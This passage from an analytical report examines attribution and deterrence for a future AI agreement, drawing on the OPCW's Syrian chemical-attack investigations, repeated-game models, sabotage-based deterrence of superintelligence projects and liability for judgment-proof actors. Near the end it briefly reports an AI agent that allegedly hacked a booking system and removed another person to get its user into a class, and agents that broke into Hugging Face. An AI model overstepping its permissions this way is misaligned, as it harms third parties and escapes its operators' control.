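Witnesses, including at least five people who had been watching for aircraft around Hama, consistently pointed to Hama airbase, one of the four that remained. The air force had assigned several of the helicopters there to the Tiger Forces, an elite unit fighting nearby.

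In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the team Hama's flight records for the day of the attack, but they list no matching flight. Experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. If so, the missing entry is only weak evidence that the flight didn't take place. The team also could not authenticate recordings of the pilot's alleged radio messages, and it never visited Kafr Zeita. No single piece of evidence proves the team's conclusion, which depends on how well the chemistry, ballistics, satellite images and testimony fit together.

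### What the team may not decide

The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that party was responsible, which it explains as having a sufficient and reliable body of information. International inquiries commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof needed for a criminal conviction. The standard sets no percentage, so governments reading the same report can disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a penalty. A treaty that required 75% or 90% confidence would leave less room for such disagreement, though investigators would still have to turn mixed evidence into a number.

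The team can identify individuals, groups and governments, but it only establishes facts. It can't convict anyone, make a final finding that a state broke the convention, or force anyone to hand over evidence. It reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and it passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares case files for courts. In the published report on Kafr Zeita, the OPCW blacked out the commanders' names. Would-be violators therefore learn which state and unit the team blamed, but an officer who orders a chemical attack can still hope to remain publicly unnamed.

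Because the team has no say in penalties, its members have less reason to slant a finding towards a particular penalty. But governments still decide whether to punish, so the team can raise *a*, the chance of correct attribution in the earlier inequality, without raising *s*, the chance of punishment afterwards.

### Where the years went

The table divides each delay at June 2019, when the team started work.

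| Attack | Party blamed | Report | Years before June 2019 | Years after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24–30 Mar 2017 | Syrian air force | 8 Apr 2020 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Saraqib, 4 Feb 2018 | Syrian air force | 12 Apr 2021 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Douma, 7 Apr 2018 | Syrian air force | 27 Jan 2023 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Marea, 1 Sep 2015 | Islamic State | 22 Feb 2024 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
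| Kafr Zeita, 1 Oct 2016 | Syrian air force | 21 Jan 2026 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 9.3 |

The median delay is 4.8 years, compared with about seven months for the nine cyber operations discussed earlier. For Ltamenah, most of the delay came before the team existed, and the team then took less than a year. In the later cases, more of the delay came after June 2019, but much of that time was spent waiting rather than investigating.

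In the Kafr Zeita case, the Fact-Finding Mission took five years and four months to confirm the attack. Another two years passed before the team that identifies perpetrators took up the case, and it published its report 22 months later. Identifying the culprit therefore took about a fifth of the total time. The OPCW had gained the power to name perpetrators three and a half years before the mission finished, so the lack of a mandate can't explain the rest.

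Douma followed a similar pattern. The mission took 11 months, another 22 months passed before the team took up the case, and the team then spent almost two years on it. The joint mechanism's work on the sarin attack shows that an international body can be much faster if it already has a mandate and receives the case promptly.

The delay weakened some of the evidence. Witnesses to the Kafr Zeita attack struggled to remember details eight years later, and the site had changed so much that the team expected to learn little from a visit. But the cylinder was still in storage, and chemists could examine it with a method that did not exist when the attack happened.

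### The dispute over Douma

The team's most contested attribution is for the attack on Douma, which killed 43 people. Syria and Russia said the attack was staged, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. In an engineering assessment that leaked in 2019, an OPCW inspector concluded that the two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. A second former inspector objected to how the Fact-Finding Mission had reached its findings. After an internal inquiry, the OPCW's director-general replied in 2020 that neither man had seen all the evidence.

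That reply asked outsiders to trust the organisation under criticism, but the team's investigation gave them more evidence to judge. The team tested the claims that opposition fighters had planted the cylinders and bodies, and that the gas had come from a nearby rebel warehouse. It drew on 70 samples, 66 interviews, satellite images and ballistic tests, and found no support for either claim. It concluded that one cylinder had hit a rooftop and broken open without going all the way through, releasing gas into the building below. That finding directly answers the engineering objection, although the critics could still complain that the OPCW was checking its own earlier work.

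The team has also blamed one of the Syrian government's enemies, which may ease any suspicion among critics that it exists only to condemn that government. Arab News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Daesh for 2015 Syria attack* reports that the team concluded Islamic State had fired mustard gas at Marea, partly because nobody else had the means and motive. An AI body would gain similar credibility if it cleared some suspects and blamed parties on more than one side.

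### What followed the reports

Powerful states may want an international body to confirm what they already believe, but they don't necessarily wait for it before they act. The heaviest penalty for Douma came a week after the attack, when the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government targets. The OPCW team named the culprit almost five years later. After two Russians were poisoned with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, more than twenty governments expelled Russian diplomats before the OPCW had finished its tests. Britain had already identified the poison, so Shany and Schmitt think it went to the OPCW to make its accusation more credible.

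The convention's own penalty took longer, and it was a small loss for a government fighting a civil war. In response to the team's first report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare any remaining chemical weapons, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021, four years after the Ltamenah attacks, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, which they had never done to a member before.

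The European Union has also sanctioned officials and scientists of President Bashar al-Assad's government over chemical weapons. EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, says the EU might consider further measures after the Kafr Zeita report, but by then Assad had been out of power for more than a year.

The International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), a group of 40 states and the EU, says court proceedings over chemical weapons are under way in several of its member countries. In the best-known case, French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in 2023. France's highest court annulled it in 2025 because he was a serving head of state when it was issued, but its ruling allows for a new one. The case concerns attacks in 2013, which the OPCW team has not investigated.

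Despite these measures, Assad's government never let the team into the country. A member of the team first entered Syria in February 2025, two months after Assad fled. The new government handed over documents that September, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

### Did attribution reduce the attacks?

Being named did not at first stop the Syrian government from using chemical weapons. In August 2016, the joint mechanism blamed it for chlorine attacks for the first time, and the attack on Kafr Zeita came about five weeks later. The attacks on Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma followed over the next 18 months.

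Reports of chemical attacks became rare after April 2018, although the United States accused the government of another chlorine attack in May 2019. The team's findings can't have caused this decline, since the team published its first report only in April 2020. The decision to create the team may have had some effect, because Syrian commanders learned from it that investigators would try to identify them. The attacks on Saraqib and Douma fit this explanation, since both happened during the seven months when no international body had the power to name those responsible. But the government had also used chemical weapons while the joint mechanism was operating.

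Other explanations are at least as plausible. The missile strikes of April 2018 were a much heavier penalty than an unfavourable report. The government also recaptured Douma and other besieged areas that spring, so it had fewer targets of the kind it had attacked with chlorine. All these changes came within a few months of one another, and one country's history is not enough to separate their effects.

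The stakes probably mattered too, because when the helicopter took off for Kafr Zeita, the government was in danger of losing Hama and the airbase from which it ran much of its air war. The later suspension of its voting rights in The Hague was trivial by comparison, so in the earlier inequality, *G* (the gain from the violation) was far larger than *F* (the penalty). Faster or more certain attribution would not have closed that gap, although it might have if members had agreed beforehand on a much heavier penalty.

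### Proposals for a cyber equivalent

Several organisations have proposed a body to attribute cyberattacks. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, suggested a council of states that would also rule on disputes. Microsoft proposed a public-private body in 2016 and then paid RAND, another American research organisation, to study the idea.

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) recommends a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations. It would investigate only when a victim asked, and would choose which requests to accept. The victim would open its computer logs to a small team. Other members would review the team's findings, and the accused could respond before publication. The consortium would then publish its evidence, its level of confidence and any minority opinion, and would leave punishment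 to others.

No government could join the consortium. Davis and colleagues argue that governments often rely on evidence they won't show, accuse others for political reasons, and would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking. Davis told CyberScoop, in *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*, that including governments would be too difficult politically. Davis and colleagues admit that some cases can't be solved without government intelligence, and in those cases the consortium would say so.

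This arrangement would suit a well-documented attack on a victim willing to cooperate. It would work less well for a treaty, because private experts would have trouble proving which government gave the order, and a victim that preferred to stay silent could keep a violation from ever reaching the consortium. The OPCW's team, by contrast, did not need an invitation from the Syrian government, which was the main suspect.

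Shany and Schmitt prefer a body more like the OPCW's technical staff. In workshops with officials and experts, they found that states with strong cyber capabilities saw little need for such a body. These states can already investigate and retaliate on their own, and some prefer to keep the law vague so that it doesn't restrict their operations. Shany and Schmitt see more demand among smaller states that can't investigate for themselves, victims seeking joint statements with allies, and organisations such as the EU whose sanctions must survive court challenges. They leave open design questions such as who could start an investigation, how the body would handle secret intelligence, and whether the accused could contest the evidence.

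Others doubt that attribution should be centralised. Eichensehr, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, points out that companies and research groups often attribute attacks faster and in more detail than governments, and that a new international body would take a long time to set up. The delays at the OPCW support her concern. But a company's report doesn't commit any government to act, whereas a treaty could oblige its parties to respond to a finding by the treaty's own body.

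Cyber diplomacy has not produced such a treaty. All UN members agreed in 2021 on a framework for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* warns that agreeing on norms is not enough. A ban on specific AI uses would at least give an attribution body a defined list of violations to investigate.

### What an AI version would need

The OPCW's experience suggests that an AI agreement should create the attribution body before the first violation and give it a mandate that doesn't need renewal. The same investigators should establish both what happened and who did it, which would avoid the two-year wait between the Fact-Finding Mission and the team in the Kafr Zeita case. A deadline for each report would also help.

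The OPCW's members could outvote Russia because the convention has nearly two hundred parties. If only the United States and China signed an AI agreement, each could block any decision that required a vote. They would have to let a complaint from either side start an investigation automatically, and perhaps give experts from other countries the deciding vote.

Someone investigating a prohibited AI use would rarely have evidence like the Kafr Zeita cylinder. The cylinder carried traces that were hard to fake, investigators could estimate from its brass when the gas had escaped, and the OPCW could store it for years and send samples to separate laboratories. Malicious code and computer logs can also go to separate laboratories, but anyone with access can alter a file without leaving such traces. Physical damage may still help, as in the grid example, where investigators could compare the times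 of the recorded commands with the times the breakers opened.

On the other hand, the victim would usually cooperate, because a state whose power grid has failed has strong reason to let investigators in. The OPCW's team spent years shut out of Syria because the government that controlled access was also under suspicion.

The AI provider's log might be the best substitute for the cylinder. It could show which account was used and when, what the user requested, and what the model then did. Nothing the team obtained on Kafr Zeita recorded the attack in such detail. If the agreement required a *sealed log*, a record that stays closed until an incident or another agreed condition, investigators could open the relevant part within days. They would still have to find out who was behind the account.

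The Syrian flight records show the risk of letting a suspect keep the log. A provider could guard against later tampering by computing a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and depositing it with the treaty body. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but investigators could later recompute it from the log, and any change would produce a different result. The fingerprint would not help if a government running its own model left the attack out of the log from the start, as the Syrian air force may have done with its flight.

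Providers would also have to keep the logs long enough for investigators to use them. If the only record of the Kafr Zeita attack had been a log deleted after a year, it would have been gone for more than six years when the team opened its investigation.

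## Many small violations and one decisive violation

The OPCW took more than nine years to blame the Syrian air force for the attack on Kafr Zeita. A penalty that late can still deter a government that wants to keep using a banned weapon, but it does little to deter one that needs to strike only once, and nothing if the victim can no longer respond. The earlier inequality covers a single decision and assumes that the victim survives, so repeated violations and a decisive strike each need a separate calculation.

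### How much delay the threat can survive

Suppose a state uses AI to steal secrets from foreign companies month after month, in breach of an agreement. The theft gains it *g* a month compared with complying. After *k* months investigators attribute the theft, and the victim stops it and imposes a penalty that costs the thief *L* a month from then on. The thief values each month's gain or loss at δ times that of the month before. This *discount factor*, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient state. Over the whole future, violating is worth

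(g(1 − δᵏ) − Lδᵏ) ÷ (1 − δ)

The term with *g* adds up the gains before attribution, and the term with *L* adds up the losses afterwards. Complying is worth zero on this scale, so it pays when the losses are at least as large as the gains:

δᵏ ≥ g ÷ (g + L)

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.8. A thief with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 complies only if attribution takes about four months or less. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is about 22 months.

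| Monthly penalty, if the monthly gain is 1 | Longest delay at δ = 0.95 | Longest delay at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 2 months | About 9 months |
| 0.25 | About 4 months | About 22 months |
| 0.5 | About 8 months | About 40 months |
| 2 | About 21 months | About 109 months |

A factor of 0.99 a month is close to the 10% annual discount rate in the grid example. The factor falls to about 0.95 if the leader also sees a 4% chance each month of losing office and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Governments took a median of seven months to name the culprit in the nine cyber operations discussed earlier. With that delay, a penalty of 0.25 is enough to deter the patient thief, but the impatient one requires at least 0.43. With the OPCW team's median of 4.8 years, the penalty would have to be about 0.8 for the patient thief and about 18 for the impatient one.

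These figures assume that the penalty never ends. If the victim lifts it after two years, the patient thief's limit drops from 22 months to about five. Governments that lift sanctions early therefore need much faster attribution.

The folk theorem in game theory holds that sufficiently patient players who interact repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, because each can threaten to stop cooperating. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the theorem to players who see each other's actions only after a fixed delay, but finds that delay can rule out some outcomes when players are less patient. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends it to delays of random length, including cases where some information never arrives. Cooperation is therefore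 possible in principle even when attribution is slow. But the theorem applies to players who care almost as much about the distant future as about today, which few governments do.

### Why repetition helps the enforcer

Repetition also gives investigators more chances. Suppose each violation is worth 1 to the operator and investigators have a 10% chance of attributing it. The penalty for a single violation must exceed 10 to deter it. Over 20 violations, the chance that investigators attribute at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If attributing one leads them to the other 19, perhaps because a provider's records show everything the same account did, the parties can punish the whole series. The series is worth 20 to the operator, so a total penalty above about 23 is enough to deter it, which is about 1.1 per violation instead of 10.

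Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the same formula to inspections of AI chips. If a state tampers with 1,000 chips and inspectors test one finished chip in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one that was tampered with.

In the example with 20 violations, the operator's total risk of being caught passes Tyler's minimum of about 30% at the fourth violation. But if AI agents hide each violation the same way, the chances of being caught are not independent. If that method has a 10% chance of being flawed, the total risk stays near 10% however often the operator attacks.

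### Violations too small to answer

Governments often ignore small violations because responding would harm them more than the violation did. An operator can exploit this by dividing an operation into parts that are each too small to provoke a response, which strategists call *salami slicing*. Investigators may then attribute every part to the operator without deterring any of them. In the repeated-game condition, *L* is then zero, so deterrence would require δᵏ to be at least 1, and no delay is short enough to achieve that.

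Limits on AI research are open to the same tactic, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI expects AI's usefulness to AI researchers to grow smoothly, so a rival could rarely point to one step that broke the limits. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar range of conduct, from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. They think an agreement's stability may depend heavily on how states handle the cases in between.

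The parties could add up small violations and respond when the total reaches a limit. This would cap the damage, though an operator could still do just under the limit's worth of damage each year. It would also require much better attribution than punishing one large attack does. If investigators can trace only a tenth of the intrusions, an operator that has carried out 100 will appear to have carried out about ten. The parties would have to set the limit at about a tenth of the harm they were willing to tolerate, or find a way to estimate the harm from untraced intrusions.

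Another option is to leave the threshold unclear. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and that no rival seems eager to test this. Suppose an operator thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. An attack of size 9 then carries a 45% risk of a response. But if the victim does nothing, the operator learns that the threshold is above 9 and can repeat attacks of that size with little fear. Ambiguity therefore protects better against one large attack than against a series of smaller ones.

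### A violation that disarms the victim

The Cold War is the usual example of repeated play producing stability. In the Bloomberg Opinion article *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to the Cold War but doubts that the race is stable enough for the comparison to hold. One reason for doubt is that a violation might succeed so completely that there is no next round.

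Let *e* be the probability that a successful violation leaves the victim unable to punish anyone. The victim can carry out its threat only in the remaining cases, so the single-act inequality becomes

G < (1 − e) × d × a × s × F ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

For an ordinary blackout, *e* is close to zero. It would be higher if the blackout began an invasion, and higher still if the attacker could destroy the victim's nuclear forces. The table shows the penalty needed to deter a violation worth 10 in two cases. The first uses the chances and three-year delay from the grid example. In the second, punishment is immediate and certain whenever the victim can still act.

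| Chance that success disarms the victim | Penalty needed, grid example | Penalty needed, certain and immediate punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 10 |
| 50% | 296 | 20 |
| 90% | About 1,480 | 100 |
| 99% | About 14,800 | 1,000 |

As *e* approaches 1, the required penalty grows without limit, but real penalties are limited because a state can't lose more than everything it has. If the worst available penalty is 1,000, deterrence in the grid example fails once *e* passes about 85%. With better forensics, the required penalty is the one in the right-hand column instead of the middle one, but it still grows without limit.

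*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for nuclear war. A state weighing a first strike has a chance π of destroying its rival's arsenal before the rival can fire back. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here *D* is the damage retaliation would do to the attacker, and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 when π is 10%, but only about 20 when π is 99%. When π is 100%, it only has to be worth more than 10, whatever the value of *D*.

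The same paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match capable people at most mental work, offers no credible second strike, because the winner, if it kept control of its AI, would dominate the loser completely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that advanced AI could find a rival's missile submarines or make missile defence able to stop every missile, but reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a far more intelligent AI directed them. If Fearon is right, *e* stays well below 1 and nuclear retaliation remains possible.

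However, the choice to attack depends on what the attacker believes about *e*. If a government wrongly thinks it can disarm its rival, it won't fear the retaliation that would follow. A government may also strike first because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to disarm it.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

People often say that punishment can't deal with irreversible acts. This is true of some of them, but it depends on what is irreversible.

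Deterrence can still work when the harm is irreversible but the victim's state survives. If a blackout kills hospital patients, the government that caused it still has exports and foreign assets to lose, and officials who want to travel. No term in the inequality measures whether the damage can be repaired. Societies rely heavily on punishment to prevent murder, which is also irreversible.

Each failure of deterrence does more harm when a single violation can be decisive. If deterrence has a 5% chance of failing in any year, it has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 years. The same compounding that helps investigators catch repeat violators here raises the risk to the public. A country can live with that risk if it can repair the damage, but not if a failure means 100,000 deaths. A released pathogen could also keep killing people after the culprit has been punished. Rendall and colleagues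 consider it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail, although its record so far has encouraged people to act as if it will last forever.

An advantage can also be irreversible. In the theft example, the thief stopped gaining when investigators attributed the theft. But a state that has stolen an aircraft design keeps the knowledge whatever penalty follows. If the gain of *g* a month continues forever, complying pays only when

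Lδᵏ ≥ g

With a discount factor of 0.95 and a delay of seven months, the monthly penalty must now be at least 1.43 instead of 0.43. A penalty of 0.25 would fail even if investigators identified the thief on the first day. Deterrence is still possible, but because the penalty can no longer stop the gain, it must outweigh all of it.

In the extreme case, a violation gives a state a *decisive strategic advantage*, and the state could then refuse any penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term: technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder can sustain this position indefinitely.

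Then nobody is left to enforce the agreement, and *e* reaches 1. A treaty with many parties offers some protection, because an attack that disables one of them may leave the others able to punish it. States with nuclear weapons similarly protect themselves by hiding some of their missiles at sea. Neither arrangement would help against an advantage that worked on every enforcer at once.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

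If a rival could no longer be punished once it succeeded, any effective threat must take effect before then. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this principle to *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They call their proposed deterrence scheme *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). They expect that any state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would have to assume that its rivals will "maim their project before it nears completion". The rivals would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities.

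The main trigger they suggest is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. This is a use of AI, so an agreement could prohibit it. Rendall and colleagues think AI has arguably begun to speed up its own development, which makes it hard to say when the ban would apply.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the scheme is a form of preemption and doesn't depend on retaliation. States would sabotage a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for it to do harm. The threat works even if no one can tell who carried out the sabotage. Rivals must still find the project, but the largest data centres are hard to bury or hide because they give off so much heat.

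Deterrence by denial, such as sabotaging a project early, can make deterrence by punishment workable again. To extend the earlier example, suppose a project worth 10 has a 99% chance of disarming the victim if it succeeds, but sabotage cuts its chance of success to 20%. The expected gain falls from 10 to 2, and the victim can still punish in about 80% of cases, up from 1%. The penalty needed to deter the project drops from about 14,800 to about 37, provided that the victim punishes failed attempts as reliably as successful ones.

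Critics doubt that sabotage can do this much. MIRI argues that it would usually delay a project without stopping it, because developers keep saved copies of a model and can return to the last good one. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither managed to halt AI development. A state that expects sabotage to delay its path to world dominance by six months is unlikely to give up. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten assets unrelated to AI, and MIRI considers such threats of punishment much more likely to lead to war.

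Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from researchers at RAND. A state that obeys the threat abandons its project, and a state that defies it loses the project to sabotage, so it ends up about equally badly off either way. Iklé made the same complaint about weak responses, that the cheater risks nothing by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defiance would hurt the state more than the objection assumes. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. Rejecting talks and inspections would also show that its intentions were hostile, which rivals could use to justify stronger measures. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the stronger measures that worry MIRI.

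Delaying the most advanced AI systems has some value even if it never prevents them altogether. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could hold them back for a while, which would give researchers time to make them safer. They doubt this delay could last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. If developers also learn to block cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes may be the only threat left.

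MIRI fears that automated research could lead to superintelligence too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the process at months to years. Even on that timeline, public attribution might come too late, since it takes a median of seven months.

Aarne and Petrie show that fast detection can deter a violator even if nobody sabotages or punishes it. In their model, two powers agree to limit AI development, and when one detects the other cheating, it abandons the limits and joins the race. Cheating is unattractive if

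W × (1 − c) × p < 1

*W* is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and *p* is the cheater's chance of winning. If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 74%. Quick detection keeps *p* close to 50%, because the other side can start racing before it falls far behind. But if *W* is 2, *p* must stay below about 56%. In the model, losing the race is also no better than a shared catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this may make cheating look less tempting than it is.

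Threats to act early also carry dangers. A government that bombs a data centre acts on a forecast of what the machines inside would have produced, which could easily be wrong, whereas an investigator can examine the actual damage after a blackout. Rendall and colleagues note that states have often started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also see reasons for restraint, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction.

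*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a balance based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and reliably disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to work it can't yet see.

MIRI would instead set limits that apply much earlier and are easier to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its draft treaty, which bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². The treaty also prohibits clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. These limits would stop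 a project long before it could disarm anyone, leaving time for sanctions to work and, if they fail, for the parties to shut the project down. But the treaty would also ban training new models well below the level of today's best, and it would require giving inspectors continuing access to data centres in both countries.

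## Actors whom punishment does not reach

A violator escapes punishment if a decisive strike disables the victim. Even when the victim can respond, punishment can fail because the violator can't bear the penalty, doesn't fear it or doesn't expect it.

Suppose someone with assets of $1 million runs an activity that could cause $1 billion of harm. A court can order payment of the full $1 billion but can collect only $1 million, so the owner loses no more from the larger accident than from one that does $1 million of harm. Such an owner is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to bear a penalty as large as the harm caused. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care people take. If *x* is the cost of precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the owner's assets, society is best off when the owner minimises

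x + p(x)h

But a risk-neutral owner whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises

x + p(x)y

A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5% prevents $5 million of harm a year on average. It saves the owner only $5,000, so an owner who thinks only about money won't pay $8,000 for it.

That result assumes *strict liability*, under which the owner pays for any harm the activity causes. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays only if they took too little care. If the safeguard counts as enough care, buying it removes the owner's expected payment of $10,000, so it is worth spending $8,000 on it. But the owner would not spend $20,000 under either rule.

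The same limit applies to deliberate violations. A criminal group with $1 million that faces the 9% chance of punishment from the grid example can expect to lose at most $90,000 in fines, so a ransom of $100,000 is worth the risk. Prison can deter people who have no money, which is why Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate people who can't pay from people who aren't caught, whom earlier writers often grouped together. Better attribution helps only with the second group.

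### Undeterrable or only hard to deter

An *undeterrable actor* is one whose choice no available penalty would change. Many actors whom people call undeterrable are only hard to deter.

| Actor | Why punishment fails | Undeterrable? |
|---|---|---|
| Person or company with few assets | Can't pay the penalty | By fines, but prison may deter the people involved |
| Group that accepts death or prison | Doesn't count the penalty as a loss | Yes, unless it values something else that others can threaten |
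| Criminals sheltered by a state | Police can't reach them | No, they still value money and freedom |
| State already under heavy sanctions | Few sanctions are left to add | No, but only force or the promise of relief may work |
| Regime that expects to fall | Expects to lose everything anyway | Often, though its officers may not be |
| Operator who wrongly expects to escape | Underestimates the risk | No, if evidence can change its mind |

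Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose leader prophesied an apocalyptic war, is a common example of a group that did not fear punishment, but it may partly be a case of false confidence. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Japan had the death penalty and eventually executed the leader and 12 followers. The group did care about the police, since it timed the attack partly to disrupt a raid it expected, and some members then spent years in hiding. It had also used sarin the year before in the city of Matsumoto, where police at first suspected an innocent resident, so the leaders may have thought they could escape punishment again.

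Some criminals escape punishment because a state shelters them. Bendiek and Bund describe an exchange in which criminal groups in Russia attack foreign targets with impunity and Russian intelligence services draw them into state operations. They want the EU to act against the services the groups rely on, such as hosting, because it can do so without knowing who carried out a particular attack. The United States, Britain and Australia have already sanctioned two Russian hosting companies, Zservers and Aeza.

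Further sanctions can do little to deter a state that is already under most of the available ones, such as North Korea. The UN Security Council has banned most of its exports and capped its oil imports because of its nuclear programme. Suppose that all possible sanctions would do North Korea 100 units of harm and that it already bears 95. Sanctions for a new violation could then add only 5, however quickly investigators identified the culprit. Other governments could lift sanctions worth 30 units and threaten to restore them, which would give North Korea 35 to lose, but this would also reward its earlier conduct. Many of the available sanctions against China, Iran and Russia are also already in force, and Bendiek and Bund report that these three countries and North Korea account for almost three-quarters of the publicly reported state-backed cyber operations since 2000. Military retaliation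 remains possible, but the threat of it is credible only against the gravest attacks.

A regime near collapse has even less to fear from a late penalty than a leader who may soon lose office. But the officers who must carry out an attack may expect to outlive the regime and so still fear punishment. Before invading Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush warned Iraqi soldiers that they would face prosecution if they obeyed an order to use weapons of mass destruction. AI makes such warnings less useful, because a leader who can give the work to AI agents needs fewer people who might refuse.

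### Harm that nobody intended

An AI agent can also do harm that its operator did not order or want. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Threatening the user with punishment for hacking would have achieved little if he didn't know the agent would do it, and nobody can punish the agent. A penalty can only change how carefully the developer builds and tests the agent, or how closely the *deployer* (the person or company that puts it to work) supervises it.

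Criminal law is poorly suited to punishing AI companies. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) points out that American and English courts generally look for a person with a guilty mind before convicting a company of a serious crime. Slabe proposes a new offence based on a 2023 British law on failure to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. That burden would fall on the company because it holds most of the evidence.

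When punishment depends on victims suing, they may choose not to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. If other victims do the same, the chance of punishment will stay low even when it is clear who was responsible.

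A victim who does sue must also decide whom to blame, since responsibility may be divided among the model's developer, a cloud company, a business that customised the agent and the user. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the standards for reasonable care are still taking shape. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light.

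### Punishing a sponsor or host

The main reply to these difficulties is to punish someone within reach. Even if terrorists don't fear death, the state that armed them may fear retaliation. Lieber and Press (2013) make this argument about nuclear terrorism in *The Sham of All Fears*. American officials worried that a hostile state might secretly give terrorists a bomb, let them use it and avoid retaliation. Lieber and Press argue that neither the group nor its sponsor would remain anonymous.

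Lieber and Press began with records of conventional terrorist attacks. Investigators had traced about three-quarters of the attacks that killed 100 people or more. They had also traced 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press attribute these results mainly to intercepted communications, informants and tips from allies, and less to laboratory analysis of bomb material than the public debate suggests.

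Once the group is known, identifying its sponsor should be easier. A state would entrust a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and intelligence services would probably know about the relationship. Most such groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013, Pakistan was the only state that both sponsored terrorism and had enough nuclear material for a weapon. In the Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, the same two researchers also urge American officials to stop playing down their ability to trace an attack, because doing so encourages enemies to think they can stay hidden.

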